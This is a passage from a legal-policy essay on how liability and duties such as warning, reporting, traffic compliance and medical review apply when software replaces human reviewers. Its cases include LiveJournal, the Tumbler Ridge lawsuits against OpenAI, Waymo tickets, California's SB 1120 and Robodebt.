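It is unsettled whether a company "knows" what only its software has detected. Diamantis suggests that a company knows whatever is on its servers. That is very broad, because a large platform stores more than its staff could ever read. A narrower rule could count only specific alerts as knowledge, such as a message that a particular account has made a threat. This would stop a company from avoiding knowledge by leaving its alerts unread, although it could still switch them off.

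### LiveJournal's moderators

US copyright law gives websites a "safe harbour" from damages for material that their users upload. To qualify, a site must have no actual or red-flag knowledge of the infringement, or must remove the material quickly once it has such knowledge. The material must also be on the site "at the direction of a user". The law does not require sites to monitor uploads.

*Mavrix v LiveJournal* (2017) shows how human review can put this protection at risk. LiveJournal hosted a popular celebrity gossip forum called "Oh No They Didn't!". Users submitted posts, and a team of moderators published about a third of them. The moderators were mostly volunteers, led by a LiveJournal employee. Mavrix, a photo agency, found 20 of its photographs in the published posts and sued LiveJournal without first asking it to remove them.

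The trial court ruled for LiveJournal, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back. It reasoned that if the moderators were LiveJournal's agents, LiveJournal itself might have published the posts, and the safe harbour might not apply. The moderators' knowledge could also matter. Some of the photographs carried watermarks, and the court said a fact-finder should consider whether these made the infringement obvious.

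In Baum and Laux's terms, the moderators were gates, because no post appeared without their approval. If LiveJournal had used an automatic filter instead of moderators, Mavrix could not have attributed moderators' choices or knowledge to the company. The Ninth Circuit had already held that a site does not lose its protection by processing uploads automatically.

However, websites can still have people do safety work, because the greater risk seems to come from screening for taste. In *Ventura Content v Motherless* (2018), the same court protected a pornography site whose owner and a contractor screened uploads for illegal material. The LiveJournal moderators had gone further by choosing the posts that suited the forum.

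### Reports of child abuse material

US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they obtain "actual knowledge" of facts or circumstances suggesting an offence. Since 2024, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. But the statute expressly does not require providers to search for such material. Searching can therefore expose a company to duties and fines that it might have avoided by not looking.

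Congress wrote it this way because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If a law forced companies to search their users' files, courts might treat the companies as government agents and exclude the evidence they found.

Companies have also kept searching despite the incentive. The National Center received more than 36 million reports in 2023, most of them from a few large platforms that scan voluntarily. Public pressure and a wish to keep this material off their services are evidently strong motives. The statute's gap matters more for companies that face less public pressure.

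Much of this scanning is automatic, and the lack of human review can harm an investigation. In *United States v Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without an employee opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search because the officer saw more than anyone at Google had. Some other appeals courts have been more willing to accept a software match, so the value of having an employee look depends partly on the court.

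### Laws that protect companies that look

Congress first encountered this problem through a defamation case. In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. A New York court held in 1995 that Prodigy was responsible as a publisher, because it had content guidelines, used software to screen for offensive language and appointed people to enforce its rules. Prodigy's efforts to moderate its boards left it worse off than CompuServe, a competitor that did not review its forums in this way and had won a similar case in 1991.

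Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, and it protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. A service can now employ moderators without becoming liable for the posts they miss.

Courts have read Section 230 broadly enough to protect services even for posts they have been told about. In *Zeran v America Online* (1997), a man had complained repeatedly about false messages that linked him to jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing. The court still held that America Online was immune, reasoning in part that liability based on notice would discourage services from investigating, since every investigation would give them more notice. This immunity avoids punishing companies for looking, but it also lets them ignore what they find. Section 230 excludes federal criminal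 law and intellectual property, so it would not have settled LiveJournal's case and does not affect the duty to report abuse material.

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service loses its protection from liability if it has actual knowledge of illegal content and fails to act quickly. Article 7 adds that a service does not lose protection "solely because" it voluntarily investigates, in good faith and diligently. Hiring moderators therefore doesn't remove the protection by itself, but if a moderator finds an illegal post and leaves it up, the service has knowledge of that post and may be liable for it. For borderline material, a company may still be slightly safer if no employee looks at it. This seems an acceptable drawback of a rule that keeps companies responsible for what they do find.

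Both laws remove some of the disadvantages of looking, but they let the company decide whether to look unless another rule requires a search or imposes constructive knowledge.

### What OpenAI's reviewers had seen

In 2026 the same issue arose for chatbots. OpenAI's systems had flagged the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young woman in British Columbia, and in June 2025 the company suspended her account. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the flagged content, and that the company decided it did not show an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, which was the threshold for telling the police. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that she got around the ban by opening a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge,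 and then herself.

Victims and their families sued in California, and British Columbia later joined them. Their claims depend heavily on what people at OpenAI knew. The province alleges that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police about chats that staff had flagged as dangerous (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police (Fortune, 2026), so it doesn't appear to dispute that it discussed the matter.

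OpenAI's defence relies on other points. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In December, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. If the court accepts that OpenAI had no duty to warn, it will not matter how much the reviewers saw.

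The comparison with therapists comes from *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976). California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect others once they determine, or "should determine", that a patient poses a serious danger. "Should determine" is a constructive-knowledge test, so a therapist cannot avoid the duty by failing to notice an obvious threat. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot company because no settled professional standard exists for reading millions of conversations and, as Lior notes, the moderators are not clinicians.

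Two other lawsuits show why it matters whether a person reviewed the account. A woman suing as Jane Doe says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that the chat logs named people he was targeting. If that is right, her case is closer to *Tarasoff* than the Tumbler Ridge cases are, because a person at the company had read about identifiable targets. In *Gavalas v Google*, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son killed himself. Lior's description of the case mentions the flags but no human review.

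*AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) proposes a narrow duty to warn that would begin only after software has flagged a user and a human has looked at the case. This would limit false alarms and protect the privacy of most users. The duty would probably cover the Tumbler Ridge and Jane Doe cases, but not a case with 38 flags that nobody read. Companies could also avoid the duty by removing human review. OpenAI, for example, could stop sending dangerous accounts to staff and let software suspend the same accounts automatically.

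Lior recognises that a duty based on knowledge could lead companies to monitor less, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness. Courts may do so when a company's emails show that it stopped reviewing flags to avoid finding threats. They are less likely to if the company says it automated because it had too many flags to read, which could well be true. If the flag itself triggered the duty, a company could not avoid it by reviewing less, since it would have to decide what to do with each serious alert, whether or not a person had read it. This rule would also produce many more warnings about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

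Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes "aware" of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act does not specify whether an unread software alert makes a company aware, and it is also unclear how far a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

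## What happens to duties laid on drivers, doctors and therapists?

The law gives many duties to whoever fills a role. A driver must obey traffic signs, a doctor must prescribe with reasonable care, and a therapist must keep a client's secrets. When software takes over the work, the duty may no longer apply to anyone. Unlike with Pintarich's letter or the biased loan model, it can be clear in these cases what happened and which rule was broken, but not who is legally responsible.

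Nobody has shown that the companies in these cases removed a human to escape a duty. Robotaxi companies remove the driver because driverless rides are their product, and they save far more in wages than in traffic fines. The cases are useful because the gap in the law is easy to see, and because lawmakers have closed it in different ways.

### A U-turn in San Bruno

Early on 27 September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. Newsday (2025) reports that the officers stopped the car, found nobody in the driver's seat and wrote no ticket. The department posted that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". The officers reported the fault to Waymo.

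A San Bruno sergeant explained that officers can ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. NBC Los Angeles' *Driverless cars immune from traffic tickets in California under current laws* quotes a memo in which San Francisco's police chief told officers not to ticket cars in driverless mode for moving violations.

An ordinary traffic ticket in California is a notice to appear in court. The officer hands it to the driver, who signs a promise to appear. If the car has no driver, the process stops at the first step because the officer has no one to hand the ticket to.

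The gap in the law was probably narrower than the practical one, which was that the officer had nobody to hand the form to. Since 2012, California's Vehicle Code has defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle with an empty driver's seat as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage", and it counts a corporation as a person. A prosecutor could therefore have argued that Waymo was operating its own taxi.

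Officers could still ticket a robotaxi for parking violations, such as blocking a bike lane, because they can leave the ticket on the vehicle, but running a red light brought no fine. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket.

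### How the ticket became a notice

California addressed this problem with a 2024 law, AB 1777. Early drafts required police to cite the manufacturer whenever a car broke the Vehicle Code with its autonomous technology engaged, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024).

Jasperson (2024) opposed the bill on behalf of the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, arguing that traffic penalties are designed for individuals. If a driver ignores a ticket, the state can suspend the driver's licence or collect the money from wages, tax refunds and bank accounts. The Council doubted that these methods would work on a manufacturer and expected unpaid fines to build up. It also thought a court case was a slow way to tell a company that its car was malfunctioning, and wanted the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to handle the matter instead. The Council dropped its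 opposition once legislators removed the courts' role from the bill.

The worry about unpaid fines seems weak for Waymo, which needs a state permit and already pays its parking tickets. It is stronger for ordinary carmakers that sell cars with some autonomous features, because the DMV is less likely to have accurate details about them.

The final law lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice must state the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's number plate. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure, which began on 1 July 2026.

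1. An officer who sees a violation may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours if the officer has asked for priority review because the car seemed to put someone at risk of injury.
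4. The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the manufacturer has to fix, as a DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald.

### No fine, but a permit to lose

The notice carries no fine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, found "no specified penalties" and says it is unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. A human driver who gets a ticket is fined and, after enough violations, has their licence suspended. AB 1777 also provides that a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest the notice.

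Police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department relies on manufacturers to report their own violations. The Assembly paper found no clear way for an officer to check that a manufacturer had done so. The clearest penalty is for failing to report a violation, for which a company can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

Losing the permit is also the serious sanction for bad driving. Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke it, and according to the Assembly paper, the department had acted against two companies. One was Cruise, then owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of not showing it the full video, which Cruise denied. The 2026 regulations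 also let the DMV reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car.

In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the DMV imposed the ban by changing Waymo's permit, and that Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets. A traffic ticket could hardly have had that effect. But the DMV was responding to repeated incidents, and there is still no fixed consequence when a driverless car runs a single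 red light.

California's points system for human drivers would need changes before it could apply to a driverless fleet. A driver who collects four points in a year can lose their licence, and most moving violations count for one point. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, which would take one motorist roughly 4,700 years at about 13,000 miles a year. If the software got tickets at the same rate per mile as a motorist who gets one a decade, it would have collected about 470 in under three years. A sensible threshold for a fleet would have to be set in violations per mile, and the DMV can only calculate that rate if it receives all the notices.

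The DMV's new rules pass some of a driver's other duties to the company's remote staff. These employees must hold a valid driving licence, be able to immobilise the car and follow instructions from first responders. They must also answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one dispatcher who called Waymo spent 53 minutes on hold. The transfer is incomplete, however. Taxi drivers may drive for no more than 12 hours a day, but the rules set no limit for someone who remotely drives an ordinary robotaxi.

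People injured in a crash can still sue. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must show that it can pay damages for collisions its vehicles cause.

### Texas sends the ticket to the owner

Texas closed this gap in 2017. Its original rule, in FindLaw's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, treated the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner was in the car, and treated the system as licensed to drive. This was an attribution rule, like the ones Australia uses for government computers.

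In 2025 the Texas Legislature deleted the wording about the owner and made the driving system the operator. That change alone would have left nobody to pay a fine. Under the current law, in Counsel Stack's *Sec. 545.454. Vehicle Operators* (2026), any citation therefore goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorisation, to the authorisation holder.

The police have rarely used it. Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026) reports that Austin's police had issued six such citations by June 2026. Ticketing a human driver takes a few minutes, but an officer ticketing a driverless car must write a sworn affidavit and submit it to the municipal court.

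Austin's school district was more active. It found that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses with their stop signs out, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district had issued the company 25 tickets since the previous August, all of which Waymo paid on time. A district official took the payments as proof that Waymo knew what its cars were doing, but at a meeting in November the company at first rejected the district's account. A company this size can pay small fines indefinitely without changing its software, so fines work best alongside a permit that the state can restrict, and the 2025 Texas law provides for both.

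Both states' rules apply to Waymo because it develops and runs its own fleet, which makes it both provider and deployer. The rules would differ more for privately owned cars. If a family buys a driverless car, Texas would send the citation to the family, while California would send its notice to the manufacturer, which can change the software when the family cannot.

### Refusals by health insurers

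In health care, some legislatures have instead required a human to stay in the role. Insurers may refuse to cover a treatment they consider medically unnecessary. California law already allowed "no individual" to refuse on that ground except a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue. This kept unqualified clerks from refusing coverage, but an insurer could argue that the rule did not apply to software, because software is not an individual.

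Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, removes that argument by barring software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still use software to sort requests and speed up approvals.

The licensing duty therefore stays with the reviewing professional, and a written refusal to the treating doctor must give the reviewer's name and telephone number. The insurer must still meet deadlines and keep records confidential. Malpractice law is a weaker check, because the reviewer does not treat the patient and may not owe them a doctor's usual duty of care. Federal law also shields most self-funded employer plans from state insurance rules, so the state law does not cover them.

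The obvious way around such a law is to have doctors sign off on the software's decisions with little real review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. A 1.2-second refusal on medical grounds would breach SB 1120, because nobody can consider a patient's history in that time, but a regulator would first have to find out how long the doctor spent.

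Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal based on medical necessity individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Requiring this review may not lead to better decisions.

### Therapy without a therapist

A human therapist needs a licence, must keep what clients say confidential, can be sued for malpractice and may have to warn someone whom a client threatens. A licensing board enforces standards mainly by threatening to take the licence away, and that threat has little effect on a chatbot company that never had one.

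In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids any "individual, corporation, or entity" to provide, advertise or offer therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Because the ban names corporations, it applies even to companies that employ no therapists. The state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

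The Act also limits how therapists use AI. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling and some supporting tasks such as preparing notes, but they remain fully responsible for what it produces. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.

In a lawful service, the therapist still carries every duty. If a company breaks the ban, the Act fines it but does not impose the therapist's duties on it. The confidentiality section covers communications with a licensed professional, so someone who confides in an unlawful therapy bot has to rely on general privacy and consumer law. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot company owes a duty to warn, as the lawsuits against OpenAI show.

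Companies may also be able to avoid the ban by changing how they describe a product. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so a company could call its chatbot a wellness coach. This is risky because the definition of therapy includes any service provided to "improve" someone's mental health.

Utah's House Bill 452, also passed in 2025, instead allows mental-health chatbots and places duties directly on the company that supplies them. The company must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, with limited exceptions, may not sell or share what users tell it. The company therefore takes on part of a therapist's duty of confidentiality. Illinois preserves more of a therapist's duties, but it does so by banning a cheap service that some people might use because they cannot afford a therapist or find one with a free appointment.

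### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and physicians become less involved as the number of patients grows.

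| Patients | What the physician does | What happens if the physician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | No prescription goes out |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The prescription goes out |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | The prescription goes out, and a physician may never see it |

For the first 100 patients, the physician must approve each prescription and has much the same duties as any prescriber. If the physician carelessly approves the wrong drug, the patient can sue for malpractice and the licensing board can act. From the 101st patient on, the physician can still catch a mistake, but the patient may already have started the treatment. After the 500th, no physician considers the case of a patient outside the sample, so a malpractice claim against a physician would be hard to make, and the patient would probably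 have to sue Nolla. The licensing board cannot discipline software, although the state can end the pilot.

The state approved these stages in advance, so the decline in review is not evasion. Starting with acne creams also seems reasonable, because most mistakes with them would do limited harm. Confidentiality is less of a problem than malpractice, because federal medical privacy rules bind many health-care businesses directly, not just their doctors.

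Utah already allowed another company, Doctronic, to use AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its system, Politico reported in January 2026. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient gets paid, but it does not determine whose carelessness the patient must prove, or whether a court should compare the software with a careful doctor or with other software.

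The duty to warn patients about side effects also depends on a doctor. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states follow, a drug company meets its own duty by warning the prescriber, who is expected to pass on what matters to the patient. If software prescribes, a court would have to decide whether the software counts as the intermediary or the drug company must warn patients itself. One precedent is *Davis v Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), in which a man developed polio after receiving a vaccine at a mass clinic. No doctor had weighed the risks for him individually, and the Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people being vaccinated.

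## Do deployers remove reviewers in order to avoid duties?

Deployers have a financial reason to remove reviewers when a duty makes reviewing expensive, but there is little public evidence that any of them has acted for that reason. A wish to save time or wages is enough to explain the three best-known possible cases, which are Australia's Robodebt scheme, Meta's product reviews and Amazon's warehouse dismissals. Amazon's case comes closest to avoidance, because its lawyer told a regulator that supervisors had no input into dismissals.

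### What a reviewer is worth to the lender

Invented figures for the imaginary lender, which refuses 100,000 applications a year, illustrate the incentive. The lender pays its reviewers €40 an hour and gains €300 each time a reviewer catches a wrongful refusal, because it keeps a customer who would have repaid the loan.

| What the lender does | Cost of review | Errors caught | Value to the lender | Result |
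|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute glance at each refusal | €67,000 | 400 | €120,000 | Gains €53,000 |
| Ten-minute review, as Rule A requires | €667,000 | 1,000 | €300,000 | Loses €367,000 |
| No review | €0 | 0 | €0 | €0 |

If the law doesn't regulate reviewing, the lender pays for a brief review. Rule A forbids this by requiring reviews to last at least ten minutes. With reviews that long, the lender would lose €367,000 a year, so it removes the reviewers. The 400 applicants a year who would have benefited from a brief review then get no review, although the legislature wrote Rule A to help them.

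A legislature could still have a good reason to want the longer review. It catches 600 more errors than the glance for another €600,000, or €1,000 per extra error. The lender gets back only €300 of that. But if a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant more than €700, perhaps because the next lender charges a higher rate, the longer review is worth its cost overall.

Suppose the legislature adds a duty like Rule B's, which applies only to refusals nobody has reviewed. If this duty costs more than about €3.67 a refusal, the lender keeps its reviewers, because removing them would cost more than the €367,000 it loses by keeping them.

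In general, the lender does better with a reviewer than without one if

(w × t ÷ 60) < (e × v) + d

where w is the hourly wage, t is the minutes spent on each refusal, e is the share of refusals in which the reviewer catches an error, v is what the lender gains from each error caught, and d is the cost per refusal of duties that apply only when nobody reviews. Under Rule A, the left side is €6.67 and e × v is €3, so d has to be more than €3.67.

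The formula undervalues reviewers because it leaves out reputation and the staff time spent on appeals from applicants whom a reviewer would have approved. Reputation may matter more to a well-known bank than to a little-known lender.

It also assumes that the lender obeys the law. A lender could ignore Rule A and have its reviewers keep glancing, which earns it €53,000 a year more than removing them. If the regulator has a 5% chance of catching it in any year, the fine would have to exceed about €1.07 million to make this less profitable on average than removing the reviewers. The €3.67 threshold likewise assumes that a token review doesn't end the duty. A three-second click costs about three cents, so if a click ended the duty, the lender would hire a clerk to click as soon as the duty cost more than that.

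The same figures show why a deployer's motive is hard to infer from its actions. At €40 an hour, the lender ends the review because of Rule A. If reviewers cost more than €72 an hour, even the glance loses money, and the lender would remove them with or without Rule A. It would also remove them if the software improved so much that a glance caught fewer than about 222 errors a year. In all three cases, an outsider would see the reviewers leave and the duty lapse. To show avoidance, one has to show that the deployer would have kept its reviewers if the duty had not existed.

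### Diamantis's claim

Diamantis makes the most direct claim that companies automate to escape liability. He argues that courts cannot attribute software's conduct to a company as they would an employee's. The abstract of *Employed Algorithms* states that some corporations have discovered this loophole and are "rapidly automating business functions to limit their own liability risk", but the abstract names no company that has done so.

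An earlier post by Diamantis, *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, made the same point, predicting that businesses that want to manage their liabilities "will seek the safe haven" of algorithms. Like the lender's calculation, this is an argument from incentives, and it needs evidence of what companies have done.

In a 2021 interview, *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*, Corporate Crime Reporter asked Diamantis whether companies see replacing employees with AI as a way to avoid liability. Diamantis said, "I'm not aware of a corporate memo" proposing algorithms to avoid prosecution, but maintained that companies do use them to avoid criminal and civil liability.

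Diamantis's leading example of a company that prosecutors could not charge was Uber, whose self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The prosecutor reportedly declined to bring a manslaughter case because no individual employee had the required mental state. The case may show a gap in criminal law, but it doesn't show why Uber wanted self-driving cars. Uber also still had a human in the car, a safety driver who sat behind the wheel and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

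Diamantis's comparison with independent contractors is better support. Companies have long reclassified employees as contractors, partly to limit their liability, so it would be surprising if none had thought of doing something similar with software. But reclassifying workers also saves a company the cost of their benefits. Since both reasons favor reclassification, which one mattered can't be inferred from the decision alone. Diamantis's claim remains a plausible prediction supported by an analogy.

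### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded repayment from welfare recipients who appeared to have under-reported their income. It began with pilots in 2015, moved online in September 2016 and continued in various forms for four years.

The government had already been comparing the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Under the older system, a mismatch only prompted a closer look. According to Barnold Law (2023), a law blog, the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment went to manual review. A compliance officer checked each file for relevant information.

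The officer's check mattered because welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax data often covered a whole year. Robodebt's software divided the annual figure by 26. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would assume they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work. An officer who checked the job's dates could have spotted the mistake.

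LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that by the end of 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Officers had once reviewed about that many in a year. The royal commission's report, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people during the online phase, so debts based on wrong data went out without review.

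According to the commission, the motive was money. In a passage reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's page, gives suggested savings of A$1.5 billion and debts of A$1.7 billion against 453,000 people. Citing the commission, it puts the final net cost to the government at A$565 million after refunds and other expenses.

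The department had an even stronger incentive than the lender to drop the checks. The lender makes money when a reviewer catches an error, but a department with a savings target has smaller savings to report whenever an officer cancels a false debt. The department bore the cost of those errors only when the government had to repay the money.

Holmes also found "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of legal foundation from coming to light. This is evidence of bad intent, but the officials were hiding a breach. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that raising debts by averaging contravened the Social Security Act. It would have been just as unlawful if an officer had done the division by hand, so removing the officers did not end any duty to calculate debts lawfully. Robodebt is strong evidence that a government will remove human checks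 on a huge scale to save money, but it is not an example of a government escaping a legal duty by removing them.

### Meta's product reviews

Until 2025, Meta's risk assessors had to approve a new feature before the company could release it to billions of users. They checked whether the feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Internal documents obtained by NPR showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*).

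Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but humans still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those where the team asks for more feedback.

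Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits them. The documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, warned that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Product teams are a poor substitute for independent reviewers because Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products.

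Meta cannot get rid of its legal duty to assess privacy risks by removing the reviewers. It has been under a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 2012, and current and former employees told NPR that the agreement made privacy reviews mandatory. The FTC's later order, in force since 2020, requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of new or modified products before launch. Launching the product triggers this duty, whether a person or a program does the assessment. Meta could be in breach if the automated review is too weak.

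Removing reviewers might help Meta indirectly. Reviewers put their objections to risky features in writing, and someone suing Meta could use those documents to prove the company knew of a danger. Fewer reviewers would probably mean fewer such documents. However, the new system produces a written list of risks for each project, which a claimant could use too. The reasons Allyn and Bond found were speed and convenience. Meta's chief privacy officer for product wrote that the change would "simplify decision-making", and the company was facing more competition from TikTok and OpenAI.

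Meta's treatment of Europe is a little more suggestive of a legal motive. An internal announcement said that its European headquarters in Ireland would keep decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU. The EU regulates platforms more strictly, so this fits the lender's calculation, in which a company keeps reviewers where removing them would be expensive. But it doesn't show that Meta automated reviews elsewhere to escape a duty, and the announcement, as reported, doesn't promise that a human will review each European product.

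### Amazon's automatic terminations

In 2018 a worker whom Amazon had dismissed from its Baltimore warehouse complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the right of US employees to act together over their working conditions. The worker had complained to human resources about a manager shortly before the dismissal, and argued that the complaint was legally protected and that Amazon had retaliated.

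Amazon's lawyer replied with a letter, quoted in NZ Herald, describing a system that tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind within 12 months, produced a termination notice. The lawyer called the criteria "entirely objective" and listed about 300 other workers whom the warehouse had dismissed in roughly a year. That was about 10% of its workforce, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

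A retaliation claim usually depends on the employer's motive, so this defence works much like the gap Diamantis describes. The letter is therefore good evidence that a company's lawyer saw a legal use for automation. But a company can use automation as a defence without having automated for that purpose. Amazon had an obvious financial reason to build the system, because tracking thousands of workers by hand would require many managers.

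The letter also included details that weakened its argument. It said that managers could override a notice if Amazon had applied a policy incorrectly. An earlier termination notice for the same worker had lapsed around Prime Day because someone had "determined it was not a good week to terminate" them. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, managers could also stop a warning if they accepted the worker's reason for being away from the station.

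Supervisors who can override the system can retaliate against a worker by not using the override. A manager could excuse everyone else's absences and let the system issue warnings to the one worker who complained. A claimant would need the override records to prove retaliation, since the dismissal record would show only missed targets.

After *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) made the letter public, Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically. It told KUOW that its outside lawyer had described the system incorrectly and that it was correcting the record with the NLRB. This reply weakens the letter as evidence of how the system worked, but it also shows that a company may prefer to describe the same process differently to different audiences. Saying that no supervisor was involved helps the company answer a retaliation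 claim, but it doesn't help when the public is angry about automated firing, where a supervisor's involvement is the better defense.

The NLRB apparently never ruled on the defence. NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018), a docket that matches the letter's place and dates, shows that the agency approved the withdrawal of a retaliation charge on 13 September 2018, nine days after the letter's date.

### What would show intent

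The best evidence that a company removed reviewers to avoid a duty would be an internal document, especially one that compares the cost of keeping reviewers with and without the duty. An email asking engineers to remove a reviewer so that "nobody at the company has seen it" would be even clearer. Such documents may exist without being known outside the company, because companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential. The motives behind Robodebt are unusually well known because a royal commission can compel people to testify and hand over records. The lack of a published memo is therefore only weak evidence that companies don't remove reviewers for this reason.

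Staffing records could help show why a lender removed its reviewers, even if no one admits the reason. Suppose the lender uses the same software in two countries, and only one of them adopts Rule A. If the reviewers disappear there just before the rule starts and stay in the other country, the rule is the likely cause. If they disappear from both, improved software or higher wages would be a better explanation. Researchers have used this sort of pattern to detect firms avoiding other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms stay just below 50 employees, the size at which a set of labour regulations begins to apply.

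This method shows what a duty caused, which is a slightly different question from what anyone intended. A court deciding whether a company acted in bad faith would still want documents. A legislature mostly needs to know whether its rule is leading companies to remove reviewers, so staffing records may be enough.

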